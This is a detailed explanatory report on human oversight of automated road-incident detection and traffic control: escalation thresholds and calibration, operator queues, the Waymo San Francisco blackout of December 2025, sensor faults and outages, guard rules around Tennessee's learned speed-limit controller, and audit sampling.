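Suppose a detector raises 1,000 alerts a day and accurately estimates the probability that each is true: 99% for 400 of them, 90% for 300, 70% for 200 and 40% for 100. The software acts on alerts above a threshold probability and escalates the rest to operators, who spend 1.5 minutes on each. As in the earlier approval example, they approve 95% of true alerts and 30% of false ones.

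| Escalate scores below | Cases a day | Operator hours | False alerts acted on | True alerts rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing escalated | 0 | 0 | 154 | 0 |
| 50% | 100 | 2.5 | 112 | 2 |
| 80% | 300 | 7.5 | 70 | 9 |
| 95% | 600 | 15 | 49 | 23 |
| Everything escalated | 1,000 | 25 | 46 | 42 |

Operators prevent 42 wrong actions in the first 2.5 hours of work, at under four minutes each. Raising the threshold from 80% to 95% prevents another 21, at about 21 minutes each. Escalating everything takes ten more hours, prevents only three more wrong actions, and leads operators to reject about 20 more true alerts. This is worthwhile only if a wrong action does at least about seven times as much harm as rejecting a true alert, even before counting the delay.

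Each action can have its own threshold, which the authority can set with the approval cost rule.

The figures in the table hold only if the scores are calibrated, meaning that about 90% of the alerts scored 90% are real, and likewise for every other score. Reviewers can check calibration by grouping alerts by score and comparing each group with ground truth. If only 90% of the alerts scored 99% were real, the software would act on 40 false alerts a day from that group instead of four. Operators would not learn this from their own cases, because those alerts never reach them. A review of 50 such alerts would usually reveal the problem, since about five would be false, compared with at most one from a calibrated detector.

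Calibration can also fail when a detector moves to a new road. In the telematics test described earlier, about one case in seven was a crash. A score that meant a 90% chance of a crash in that test would mean only about 5% on a road where one case in 1,000 is a crash, even if the detector distinguished crashes from other cases equally well in both places. The supplier therefore has to recalibrate scores on data with a realistic share of incidents.

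Calibrated scores can still be useless for escalation. About 85% of the alerts in the example are true, so a detector that scored every alert at 85% would be calibrated, but an operator could not use its scores to choose which alerts to check.

### What the operator needs to see

A handover should let the operator decide without searching for anything. For a possible stopped car on a motorway, it might contain the following.

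| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Location | Northbound, lane 1, 300 metres past the junction |
| Live view | Nearest camera, already turned, with a clip from before the alert |
| Evidence for | Radar has tracked a stationary object for 25 seconds |
| Evidence against | Other traffic in lane 1 is still moving at 60 mph |
| Action already taken | Two signs show "report of obstruction" |
| Time left | 60 seconds |
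| Default if nobody answers | Signs stay up and the case goes to a supervisor |

Showing the operator the evidence against a detection gives them a reason to check it, which helps against automation bias. Designers may be tempted to leave this evidence out because the screen looks clearer without it.

Even when a system passes an operator only one yes-or-no question, a wrong answer can undo a correct automatic decision. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account from the US transport accident investigator, describes such a case in Austin, Texas. On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo taxi correctly stopped for a school bus with flashing red lights and extended stop arms. It then sent a remote agent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while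 children were boarding. Nobody was hurt. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, so remote staff are not the only people who make this mistake.

A wrong "yes" would have kept an empty car waiting, but a wrong "no" could have killed a child, so a safer design would ask for a second opinion before acting on a "no". Waymo told US Senator Edward J. Markey's office that its software can reject an agent's suggestion, and all seven companies in the office's inquiry gave this assurance in some form. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), the office's report, argues that the Austin incident casts doubt on it. The incident proves that the software does not always catch a bad answer, but a single case is little evidence of how often that happens.

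### If nobody answers

Every request needs a deadline and a default action that takes effect when the deadline passes. The default can be to act, to wait, or to take a reversible step.

Acting is the right default when delay is worse than a mistake, as when an airbag has deployed, nobody in the car speaks, and the system must decide whether to send an ambulance. Waiting is better for a serious action that is not urgent, such as a long diversion. For a possible stopped car, the best default is usually a reversible step, such as a warning sign or a lower speed limit, which gives drivers some protection without forcing them to merge because of an unchecked alert. Since busy operators may not get round to clearing the sign, it should turn off automatically once the sensors have detected nothing in the lane for some time.

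Waiting for an operator can itself cause harm. Several driverless car companies told Markey's office that their cars typically pull off the road if they cannot communicate with remote staff in time. That default is meant for a broken or slow connection. In San Francisco, requests came in faster than the available staff could answer them, and Waymo's cars waited. Designers should therefore plan for busy operators as well as lost connections.

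### Two operators and a queue

Suppose two operators each take 1.5 minutes per case on average, so together they can clear 80 an hour. Requests come at random, at an average of 60 an hour. The operators are busy 75% of the time, but requests that bunch together still have to wait. For two operators, queueing theory gives:

Mean wait = s × u² ÷ (1 − u²)

Here s is the average time per case and u is the share of time the operators are busy. With s = 1.5 minutes and u = 0.75, the mean wait is about 1.9 minutes. The formula assumes that some cases take much longer than others. If every case took exactly 1.5 minutes, the wait would be roughly half as long.

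| Requests an hour | Operators' time in use | Mean wait | One request in 20 waits longer than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 50% | 0.5 min | 2.8 min |
| 60 | 75% | 1.9 min | 7.7 min |
| 70 | 88% | 4.9 min | 17 min |
| 75 | 94% | 11 min | 35 min |
| 90 | Overloaded | Grows without limit | Grows without limit |

At 90 requests an hour, the queue grows by ten cases an hour. After three hours, about 30 cases are waiting, and a new one will wait more than 20 minutes. Once requests fall back to 60 an hour, the operators need another hour and a half to clear the backlog. A third operator would cut the mean wait to 14 seconds at 60 requests an hour and to about 1.1 minutes at 90.

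The calculation treats requests as independent, but they are not independent in a storm or a power cut. One cause then produces many incidents at once, while rain or darkness lowers the detector's confidence in each. People also telephone about the same events. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), filed also on behalf of the city's emergency services, describes the demand during the power cut of December 2025. The 911 centre received 3,978 calls that day, compared with an average of 2,785. The fire department received 801 calls in 24 hours instead of the usual 507, because a power cut traps people in lifts and can set off building alarms.

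Cases may also take longer if a camera has failed or no crew is free. If the average time per case rises from 1.5 to 2 minutes, two operators can clear only 60 cases an hour, so even the ordinary flow of requests would overload them.

### San Francisco, 20 December 2025

Waymo, a sister company of Google, runs driverless taxis whose software relies heavily on learned models. The cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns, but sometimes a car sends a remote agent a request to confirm that it may cross. The agent gives advice, and the software still drives the car. Waymo writes in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that it introduced these checks early on "out of an abundance of caution" and that they had worked in smaller power cuts.

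On 20 December a fire at an electricity substation contributed to a blackout across nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo (2026) told California's Public Utilities Commission in a filing that 829 of its cars were in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. The times below come from that filing, SFMTA, and Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026).

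| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| About noon | The first traffic lights fail, and Waymo's cars cope without notable trouble |
| 2:20 p.m. | Firefighters reach the substation and have to move a Waymo car that is blocking traffic |
| About 3 p.m. | Waymo starts recalling some cars because its own facilities have lost power |
| About 5 p.m. | Confirmation requests rise far above normal and answers slow down |
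| 5:14 p.m. | An ambulance sets out, and a stalled Waymo car delays it by 40 minutes |
| 5:46 p.m. | The mayor texts Waymo's chief executive about a car blocking a fire engine |
| About 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends its taxi service |
| 6 to 8 p.m. | The city receives the largest number of reports about stalled cars |

Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Under the state's definition, they also made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer in which the car could not proceed without outside help. Some of these had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) and the San Francisco County Transportation Authority (2026) both describe more than 1,500 stalled cars, but that is the number of stops. There were 829 cars in the area, so they averaged nearly two stops each.

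In more than 96% of the stops, the car drove on by itself once the hold-up ended. Somebody had to retrieve the others, and Waymo told KQED of 62 such retrievals. The fact that most cars could drive on supports the view of Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, who told Fortune (2025) that this was an "operational management failure" and that Waymo should have suspended its service as soon as its cars began having trouble. By Waymo's times, it suspended the service about 55 minutes after the surge. The software's design contributed too, because hundreds of cars could send operators much the same query for the same reason.

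The suspension did not clear the streets at once, since cars still had to park or drive across the city to a depot. Stanford CIS, a law school research centre, noted that some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff might have needed to free certain cars first. A system that handles each car separately can easily miss that one is blocking another. In London in 1992, the backlog of exception messages had also generated more messages.

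City dispatchers also faced a queue when they telephoned Waymo. They made 31 calls to its hotline for emergency services, lasting two hours and 36 minutes in all, and SFMTA says they spent most of that time on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. A similar problem had occurred in June 2025, when dispatchers made five calls during another emergency without getting an effective response.

The full effect on emergency services is uncertain. SFMTA identified 42 incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday, and believes its records miss many because staff had more urgent work. Waymo knew of two cars that emergency crews had moved, while the city documented at least four such incidents. The fire engine in the mayor's text was an additional unit, and the first unit had reached that fire within four minutes.

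### What Waymo and California changed

Waymo has since added an internal alarm that goes off when requests about dark signals suddenly increase. Its staff can also mark an area as blacked out, so the cars there don't each have to ask about it. This is probably the most useful change, because one human judgement can replace hundreds. The company told city supervisors in March 2026 that it had also improved staffing for major incidents and set up a system for handling the most important problems first.

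Waymo would not say how many staff it had added. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports about 70 remote agents on duty at any time for some 3,000 cars. According to Waymo's post about remote assistance (2026), that number includes the team that deals with emergency services and collisions, so fewer than 70 are free to answer ordinary questions. All seven companies in Markey's inquiry refused to disclose how often their cars ask for help. Without that rate and the average time per request, nobody outside Waymo can do the queue calculation for its cars.

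City supervisors also objected that some agents work in the Philippines, but distance probably added little to the delay. Signals take about 0.25 seconds to reach agents abroad and 0.15 seconds to reach those in the United States, while the cars waited for minutes.

California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced state rules that require companies to answer calls from emergency services within 30 seconds and to direct their cars out of an emergency zone within two minutes of an official message. These rules address the hotline and the blocked fire engines. The California DMV also requires a company to describe how it assigns the cars' own requests and how it decides the number of agents, but sets no maximum wait for those requests. California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* applies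 the same requirement to commercial services.

SFMTA had asked for more, including emergency plans that grow with the fleet and joint exercises to test them. *Track 1A Decision* (Baker, 2026), a proposed ruling for the Public Utilities Commission, covers permits, exemptions and airports but has no section on the power cut.

On 4 July 2026, dozens of Waymo cars got stuck in traffic after a fireworks display, and some ran out of power and needed towing, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026). Organisers announce fireworks well in advance, so this surge was easier to foresee than a substation fire. In a storm on 18 November 2026, Waymo reduced its fleet beforehand and paused the service at about 11 a.m. The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* (2026) lists two cars that stalled on flooded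 streets that day, one of which blocked an intersection. Reducing the fleet early is sensible, but storms and power cuts vary, so the smaller disruption in November does not prove that the December problem is solved.

### How a control room differs

A robotaxi waiting for an operator's answer can block traffic. On a motorway, a broken-down car is a hazard whether or not the software refers it to an operator, and a slow answer leaves drivers exposed to it. Waymo could reduce the number of requests by taking cars off the road, but a control room cannot prevent breakdowns, so in a surge it has to group alerts, escalate fewer of them, or bring in more staff.

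Waymo's agents serve several cities, which helps when only one has problems. Control room operators usually cover one region and also answer telephones and direct patrols, so the 1.5 minutes they take per case may rise to three on a busy night. A neighbouring control room could take some cases if its staff can see the same cameras and have practised using them.

### Testing the escalation process

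As with detection times, an average does not show how long the longest waits are. In the example with 60 requests an hour, half of all requests wait less than 46 seconds, but one in 20 waits more than 7.7 minutes. Targets are therefore often percentiles. The City of San Francisco (2026), for example, reports that it answers 85% of non-emergency calls within one minute, above its standard of 80%.

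Even a percentile can obscure a short period of severe delays if it covers a whole month. At 60 requests an hour, a control room handles about 43,000 a month. A three-hour surge at 90 an hour accounts for 270 requests, or about 0.6% of the total, so all of them could wait half an hour with hardly any effect on the monthly figure. Managers should also look at the worst hour.

The system should also count requests that expire without an answer and record what the default action did in each case. In the same example, a third of requests would still be waiting after two minutes, so a two-minute deadline would leave all of these to the default action on an ordinary day, and managers might not realise it.

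The override rate is the share of escalated cases in which the operator rejects the system's suggestion. A low rate could mean that the suggestions are good or that operators approve everything. Calibrated scores help to distinguish the two. Operators should reject about 30% of alerts scored 70%, so if they reject only 5%, either the scores are too low or operators are not checking. Comparing a sample of alerts with what actually happened will show which explanation is right.

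These measures show what happens in a surge only if one occurs, so control rooms need drills. Staff can disconnect the software from real signs and crews, then replay a stormy day's alerts at two or three times the normal rate, with one operator absent and several cameras switched off, while colleagues phone in posing as police and ambulance crews. Useful results include the longest wait, the number of expired requests, and how long it took somebody to recognise the surge and respond.

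The computer can record much of this without cameras or sensors on the staff. Amazu and colleagues had 92 volunteers, mostly chemical engineering students, handle faults in a simulated plant, one of which set off a flood of alarms. They extracted from the simulator's logs how quickly the volunteers reacted, which alarms they acknowledged or silenced, and how many written procedures they opened. A road control room could log the same things during a drill.

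At least one drill should include more requests than the staff can clear. Otherwise the drills will test how fast people work but not whether the default actions are safe when nobody answers.

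## Keeping faults from causing harm

When a radar loses power, it stops sending data, and software can detect that within seconds. A radar blocked by an overgrown tree is more dangerous because it keeps sending data that show an empty lane, so the control room has no reason to stop relying on it. An authority therefore has to know, for every part of its system, how it would discover a fault and what protects drivers until somebody repairs it.

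### Blocked sensors and old data

A blocked or badly aimed sensor usually gives no sign of a fault, because a lack of alerts could also mean that the road is quiet. According to the Office of Rail and Road, National Highways had no robust system in 2023 for noticing radars overgrown by vegetation, and was still developing one in 2025.

Comparing neighbouring sensors can reveal the problem. If a radar tracks 900 vehicles an hour while those on either side track 1,500, with no junction between them, it has probably stopped detecting vehicles in one lane. Staff can also count alerts. A working site that averages four a day has only about a 1 in 160,000 chance of producing none for three days. But a working site that averages one a week will produce none for a fortnight about 14% of the time, so counting is little use there. The most direct check is for a patrol to stop in an emergency area and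 see whether the alert reaches the control room.

Data can also go stale. If a feed freezes at three in the morning and keeps repeating its last values, the road will still appear clear when the morning queue forms. Each reading should include the time it was measured. The software should discard readings that are too old and mark the road as "unknown" instead of "clear".

Gaps in the data are common. *Calibrating Adaptive Smoothing Methods for Freeway Traffic Reconstruction* (2026) describes a 15-mile stretch of Interstate 95 in Virginia where software recommends new speed limits from radar data. The radar is the same type used on Interstate 24 in Tennessee, but the Virginia data has more frequent and irregular gaps. The Tennessee software estimates missing values from the readings around them (interpolation). Sensors there are about 0.3 miles apart, so losing one has little effect. Losing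 three in a row would leave more than a mile without measurements, and a queue in that stretch could go undetected.

### Clocks, updates and altered roads

Mismatched clocks are hard to spot because each device works properly on its own. If camera software has to confirm radar alerts and the camera's clock is 20 seconds out, the software may examine pictures from before the car stopped and reject a true alert. Clock errors also distort tests. If a radar's clock is ten seconds slow, a detection that took 25 seconds appears to have taken 15, within England's 20-second target. An alert with a time stamp earlier than the stop itself is a clear sign of this fault. Devices should take their time from a common source, and the control centre can compare the time stamp on each message with the time it arrived.

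A software update can break something that nobody meant to change, and the damage may take weeks to appear. In London in 1992, leftover code used up the ambulance server's memory over three weeks. The Interstate 24 team has a release procedure that might have caught that fault. According to Zhang and colleagues, a new version runs for about a month on live traffic data without controlling any signs. The team then connects it to the transport department's software and works through a checklist before release. The team had followed this procedure for 16 releases by December 2024. The previous version should also stay installed so that staff can return to it quickly.

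When a road changes, the detector's map of the lanes goes out of date. England added 151 emergency areas to its all lane running motorways by March 2025. If a radar's map lacked one of them, the system might ignore a car that stopped there or place it in the wrong lane. Such faults tend to show up as odd alerts clustered at one spot, or as a lack of alerts where some would be expected. The simplest protection is to keep automatic actions switched off on a changed road until staff have updated the map and tested it by stopping a vehicle in each new area.

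### False reports planted by attackers

In 2014 the security researcher Cesar Cerrudo showed that a widely used wireless road sensor sent its readings without encryption or authentication, so somebody nearby could imitate it. Authentication, which lets the receiver verify who sent a message, prevents this forgery, but it does not stop genuine devices from giving a misleading picture of traffic. In 2020 the artist Simon Weckert made Google Maps show a traffic jam where there was none by slowly pulling a handcart containing 99 phones through Berlin.

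A planted report can look like an ordinary one, so the best protection is to limit what a single source can trigger. One report can be enough to put up a warning sign, but a lane closure or a large dispatch should need confirmation from an independent source. England sets a 20 mph limit on any report of a wrong-way driver, an exception that a hoax caller could exploit. The rule is still sensible because a real wrong-way driver may kill somebody within a minute, and operators can lift the limit once cameras show a clear road.

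Attackers could also, in principle, hide a real incident by forging readings of slow traffic that make MIDAS suppress the stopped-vehicle alert. Suppressed alerts should therefore stay in a log, and software should check the slow-traffic readings against other sensors.

### England's faults and outages

The Office of Rail and Road counted 2,331 faults in stopped-vehicle radars in its 2023 report. National Highways is supposed to repair faults that limit the system within 48 hours, unless it can justify a different approach. It repaired 65.4% in that time, and the average fault lasted 5.3 days. The remaining faults must have lasted at least 11 days on average, even if all those repaired on time took the full 48 hours. The company prioritises safety-related faults, so the longest delays may have affected minor ones, but the regulator does not break the figures down. National Highways was still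 working towards comprehensive data on repair times in March 2026.

An outage, meaning a loss of power or of a shared system, can disable many devices at once. England's all lane running motorways had 266 outages in 2024 and 280 in 2025, of which 207 were power failures. ORR reports that the median outage in 2024 lasted 4 hours 6 minutes, but the mean was 12 hours 41 minutes because 25 lasted more than a day.

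Staff can prepare for a power outage only if they know about it in advance. Electricity network operators do not have to warn customers who have no meter, so National Highways has been installing meters at the roadside. The share of outages that were planned rose from 29% in 2024 to 44% in 2025, which the regulator welcomed. However, the total also rose, from 146 to 207, so unplanned outages increased from 104 to about 116.

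The Office of Rail and Road examined several outages from 2025 in detail.

| Place and date | Length | Equipment affected | Protection for drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| All England, April | 3.5 hours | All cameras except those in two tunnels, then all emergency roadside telephones | Lower speeds, active patrols |
| M25, June | Nearly 34 hours | Radar, MIDAS, signs, signals and cameras along 1.3 km | Lower speeds, active patrols |
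| M3, July | Nearly 8 days | Three neighbouring cameras, one of them repaired within 48 hours | Lower speeds, active patrols |
| M6, November | 7 hours | Two message signs, two cameras, MIDAS and control room software for a short stretch | Lower speeds |
| M4, November | Over 4 days, but under 48 hours for equipment that drivers rely on | MIDAS and roadside telephones | Lane closure, signs and signals |

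The length of an outage is a poor guide to its seriousness. Maintenance on the control room software in July 2025 counts as a 31-day outage, though it affected roadside equipment on only one night. A six-day power cut near the M6 in 2023 affected no motorway equipment. The longest outage reported for 2024, on the M62, lasted 28 days and disabled eight MIDAS devices, but ORR lists no signals among the affected equipment.

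### How a high average hides a long gap

England's stopped-vehicle radars were available 98.7% of the time in 2025. That average would be the same whether each radar was out of use for just under five days or 1.3% of them were out of use all year and the rest never failed.

In a hypothetical network of 2,000 queue detectors, losing eight of them for 28 days lowers the network's average availability for the year by only 0.03 percentage points, even though drivers on the affected stretch have no working detectors for those four weeks.

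The official availability figure also leaves out some of the time when drivers have no protection. National Highways had to switch off up to 27% of equipment during 2024 for roadworks on the new emergency areas, and ORR excluded those devices from its figures. A radar blocked by a tree still counts as available if nobody has recorded a fault.

A full response needs several devices to work at the same time. In 2025 the average availability was 90.8% for message signs, 98.1% for cameras and 93.4% for lane signals. If they fail independently, the chance that the radar, at least one of two signs, the nearest camera and the lane signal all work is:

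0.987 × (1 − 0.092²) × 0.981 × 0.934 ≈ 0.90

Something is therefore missing about one time in ten, although an operator can often use another camera or signal.

But equipment often does not fail independently. If it did, at 91% availability both message signs would be out less than 1% of the time, yet 2.9% of the radar alarms that the Office of Rail and Road checked had failed to change a sign. There may be several reasons, but two signs on the same power supply will fail together if it does, as probably happened on the M25. Authorities should therefore also publish the longest gap at any one place and the hours when a stretch had neither radar nor cameras.

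### Limits around the Interstate 24 controller

The learned controller near Nashville chooses a speed limit of 30, 40, 50, 60 or 70 mph for each of 67 sets of overhead signs every 30 seconds. It bases each choice on traffic speed and occupancy from two nearby places and the limit it has just chosen for the next signs down the road. Training in the simulator rewarded it for slowing traffic smoothly before a queue and for posting high limits on a clear road, and penalised it for posting high limits in congestion.

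Nobody wrote the resulting rules down, so Zhang and colleagues put written rules around them.

| Written rule | Choice that breaks it | Correction |
|---|---|---|
| A limit may be at most 10 mph above the next one down the road | 70, when the next limit is 50 | The software removes 70 from the options before the model chooses |
| Limits must stay close to actual speeds | 30, when traffic is moving at 52 | Raise it to 60, or to 10 mph above the next limit if that is lower |
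| No limit may exceed the maximum for that stretch | 70, where the maximum is 55 | Lower it to 55 |
| No single limit may be higher than those on both sides | 30, 60, 50 | Change the 60 to 50 |

The traffic centre's own software checks the limits again before posting them. Operators can also lower the maximum for a stretch of road, for example during roadworks.

These guards limit the harm from a bad choice without anyone having to understand how the model made it. They are much weaker against bad data, because they rely on the same sensors as the model. If the radar reports free-flowing traffic where there is a queue, the model will probably choose 70 mph and the guards will allow it. All 67 controllers also share one learned model, so a flaw in it could affect the whole road at once.

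The guards left the model's choices unchanged up to 98% of the time, but that figure excludes signs with a lower maximum speed limit. With those signs included, the figure was 81% westbound and 87% eastbound. In the eastbound rush hour it was under 87% even without them, so the guards change more choices when traffic is heavy and the limits matter most. CPS-VO's *AI-Driven Speed Control System Marks One Year of Safer Roads on I-24*, which counts 70 million decisions in the first year, presents the 98% as "effectiveness", but the figure measures how rarely the guards changed the model's choices and does not show that the road became safer.

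### What happened on the road

There is fairly good evidence that the controller gives drivers better warnings. Zhang and colleagues used roadside cameras to reconstruct traffic speeds on 15 weekday mornings in June 2024 and simulated trips through them. When a simulated driver was about to meet traffic slower than 30 mph, the last sign showed 30 in 88.6% of cases. The older rule-based controller, which ran in the background without setting signs, would have shown 30 in 74.4%. False warnings were about equally rare with both controllers, at 1.6% and 1.7%.

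The model's measured success rate depended heavily on the choice of ground truth. It appeared to be 98% when the team scored the model against the radar data it had used to make its decisions, but was 88.6% against the more detailed camera data. Giving the model the camera data as input raised the latter rate to 94%. Coarse sensor data therefore caused nearly half of the missed warnings, so better sensors might help as much as a better model.

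The evidence on crashes is much weaker. In the year after variable limits began in June 2023, crashes that happened while a reduced limit was showing fell by 14%, from 18.4 to 15.8 a month. Crashes at other times rose by 12%, from 23.6 to 26.5. The widely quoted 26% reduction appears to be the sum of these two percentages. Total crashes barely changed, from 42.0 to 42.3 a month, while traffic grew by 6.6%. The learned controller also ran for only the last three and a half months of that year.

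The latest evaluation is more favourable. *Deploying an Artificial Intelligence-based Decision Support System (AI-DSS) with Variable Speed Limits* (2026), which the US transport department (USDOT) posted in July, reports 14% fewer crashes based on a year and a half of data. It summarises a final project report by Tennessee's transport department (TDOT). But according to a companion summary (USDOT, 2026), the project also included emergency pull-offs, longer ramps, lane control signs and upgraded traffic signals, any of which could have prevented crashes. A simple before-and-after comparison cannot separate their effects from those of the speed limits, or show whether the learned controller prevented more crashes than the old rules would have.

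Some staff now also use the controller as an informal incident detector, checking the cameras whenever it lowers speed limits at an odd time or place. It responds to unusual congestion in less than a minute on average, while the traffic centre's records begin more than nine minutes after the congestion does. Checking the cameras this way is useful, but it means a fault in the speed limits could also delay the discovery of crashes.

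### Fallbacks that work in practice

A lower speed limit is a good fallback when detection fails, because it helps even if nobody knows where a stopped car is. Britain's Highway Code gives a typical stopping distance of 96 metres at 70 mph and 53 metres at 50 mph. But a power cut can also disable the signals that would show the lower limit. The plan should therefore identify which working signals staff will use on the approach to the affected stretch, or where they keep portable signs.

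Patrols can replace some of the lost detection, but they are slower. A patrol that passes every 20 minutes will find a stopped car after ten minutes on average, while the English radar takes 16 seconds. On the 1.3 km of the M25 that lost power, one parked officer could have watched much of the road, but no authority has enough patrols to do that across a whole country. Closing a lane gives more protection where both detection and cameras have failed, but it causes queues and forces drivers to merge, so it is better suited to short stretches or quiet hours.

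If operators lose the cameras, they may keep receiving radar alerts that they cannot check. Managers should decide beforehand how to handle these alerts. Since about 5% of radar alerts are false, a reasonable rule would be to treat each one as real until an officer reaches the scene.

Staff also need a way to switch off one function without losing the rest. If an update causes a burst of false alerts on one motorway, they should be able to stop the automatic warning signs there while operators still receive the alerts and other roads run as normal. This requires separate controls for detection, alerts, signs, speed limits and dispatch, ideally for each stretch of road. Staff on duty must be allowed to use these controls without waiting for a manager.

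Hidden connections between functions can make such a switch dangerous. Turning off MIDAS in a traffic jam could also turn off its filter on stopped-vehicle alerts and flood the control room with them, unless the software keeps the filter running separately. Staff should test each switch on the live system at a quiet hour, including turning the function back on. When a learned controller is switched off, a simpler one can take over. Tennessee's older rules would be an obvious candidate, since they have already run alongside the model and, with a 74% success rate, would be far better than blank signs.

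### Keeping manual skills alive

A manual mode works only if people can still do the job by hand. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why this is difficult in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial control rooms. Skills fade without practice, so an experienced operator who has spent years watching an automatic system may perform like a beginner when it fails. The operator also has to take over when something unusual happens, which demands more skill than routine work. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automatic systems, which rarely need anyone to step in, may need the greatest investment in training.

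London's ambulance staff coped when their dispatch computer system crashed in November 1992 because they had used paper until shortly before. People who joined ten years after a successful switch to computers would never have learned the paper method. Motorway operators could similarly lose the ability to search the cameras for a stopped car or set a sequence of signals without a suggested plan.

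Operators can practise regularly without putting drivers at risk. A control room can hide the radar's alerts from one operator while a colleague handles them, then compare the stops the operator found with the radar's record. But real traffic provides few chances to practise. The 2025 tests found about 37 stops a day on an average English scheme, so half an hour on one scheme would usually include one stop or none. A recording of the same length can include several stops, along with failed cameras and blank signs.

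Bainbridge also warned that a simulator cannot reproduce faults nobody has foreseen. Some exercises should therefore leave out the instructions and make staff work out which equipment they can still trust.

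## Checking decisions afterwards by audit

Audit-based oversight lets the system act alone and relies on people checking its actions afterwards. A reviewer a week later can replay the video, compare the radar's clock with the sign's, and read the patrol officer's report, while an operator who has to approve the same action beforehand may have only half a minute and one camera picture.

### What an audit adds

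An audit never delays help, so L falls to zero in the approval cost rule, and no operator wrongly rejects a true alert. However, every false alert leads to action, because an audit comes too late to protect anyone in the case it examines. It helps only in later cases, if the authority uses the findings to make alerts more accurate or mistakes less harmful.

Reviewers also have more time per case. Suppose a system takes 30,000 actions a month. Approving them at 90 seconds each would take 750 hours. Reviewing 300 of them for ten minutes each would take 50 hours, and ten minutes is long enough to consult a second source.

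Some faults show up only when somebody reviews many cases together. If low sun triggers false alerts, each one looks like bad luck, but 30 from east-facing cameras just after dawn point to a cause. An operator who handles alerts one at a time may never notice the pattern, especially if colleagues on other shifts handle half of them.

An authority can combine the two methods. It should also audit the decisions that people approved, because approvers too pass false alerts and reject true ones.

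### What to log

A reviewer can check only what the system has recorded.

| Record | What a reviewer can check with it |
|---|---|
| Sensor readings, and video from before and after the decision | Whether there was an incident |
| Confidence score and the threshold in force | Whether the software followed its settings |
| Software version and lane map | Whether errors began with an update |
| The command sent, and what the sign actually displayed | Whether the action took place |
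| Time of each step, from a common clock | Delays between devices |
| Alerts that the software suppressed or allowed to expire | Wrong decisions not to act |
| What the operator saw and did | Whether the human check worked |
| Patrol report or other outcome | Whether the action helped |

Speed camera rules from the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, show how to make a log hard to alter. The *Speedmeter, traffic light and prohibited lane enforcement camera handbook* (2022) requires a camera to compute a code from the image, the offence data and a secret key. The camera then encrypts the image and attaches the code. The police computer decrypts the image, recomputes the code, and accepts the record only if the two codes match. Records have consecutive numbers, so a missing record leaves a gap in the sequence. They go onto storage that nobody can overwrite.

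These measures prove that nobody changed a record after the camera made it, but the record could have been wrong from the start. If the camera was applying the wrong speed limit, for example, the codes will still match.

The handbook also allows the time on a photograph to differ from a broadcast clock signal by up to ten seconds. This is accurate enough to show when an offence took place, but not to compare times recorded by two devices. If one clock is ten seconds fast and the other ten seconds slow, events that happened at the same time appear 20 seconds apart.

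An authority has to keep its logs for longer than a fault can go unnoticed, which may be years. Video takes up a lot of space, so a reasonable policy is to keep the written data for several years and delete clips after a few weeks, except for a random sample and every disputed case. The law may also set a minimum retention period.

### How many cases to review

If a share p of all decisions is wrong, the chance that n randomly chosen cases contain no error is (1 − p)ⁿ. To show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below p, reviewers need enough clean cases to bring that chance down to 5%:

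n = ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 ÷ p

If reviewers find no errors, they need a random sample of 299 decisions to conclude with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 1%, and about 3,000 to conclude that it is below 0.1%. If they find errors, they need a larger sample to support the same claim.

| Errors found | Cases needed to show a rate below 1% | Cases needed to show a rate below 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
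| 0 | 299 | About 3,000 |
| 1 | 473 | About 4,700 |
| 2 | 628 | About 6,300 |

The authority must choose the row before it starts. If reviewers who find one error in 299 cases are allowed to add 174 more and try to pass on the second row, a system with a true error rate of exactly 1% has nearly an 8% chance of passing instead of 5%.

The calculation also assumes that the cases are independent and that reviewers recognise every error. If all 299 cases come from one dry afternoon, they show little about how the system performs in rain. If reviewers miss half of the errors, 299 clean cases show only that the error rate is below about 2%. If the evidence available to reviewers cannot reveal a certain kind of error, no sample size can rule that error out.

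Managers can mix cases with known errors into an audit to measure what share of errors the reviewers catch. A team that finds 45 of 50 known errors catches about 90%, so managers need to divide the number of other errors it finds by about 0.9 to estimate the true number.

### Sampling some groups more heavily

A simple random sample consists mostly of ordinary cases on ordinary days. In stratified sampling, reviewers divide the cases into groups (strata) and take a separate random sample from each, so that they see enough of the rare or risky ones. The example below uses an invented month with 10,000 automatic actions.

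| Group | Actions | Reviewed | Errors found | Estimated errors in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning signs, normal conditions | 9,000 | 100 | 2 | 180 |
| Warning signs, heavy rain or fog | 900 | 100 | 8 | 72 |
| Crews sent automatically | 100 | 100 | 3 | 3 |

The estimate for the whole system is 255 errors in 10,000 actions, or about 2.6%. Simply dividing the 13 errors by the 300 reviewed cases would give 4.3%, which is too high because the sample contains far more bad weather than the month did. The general formula weights each group's error rate by its share of all actions:

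Overall error rate = Σ (actions in group ÷ all actions) × (errors found in group ÷ cases reviewed in group)

The sample clearly shows a problem in bad weather, but it gives a less precise estimate of the overall error rate. Ordinary cases make up 90% of the actions, and two errors in the 100 reviewed are compatible with a true rate from about 0.6% to 7%. An authority that mainly wants the overall rate should review more ordinary cases.

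### Reviewing decisions not to act

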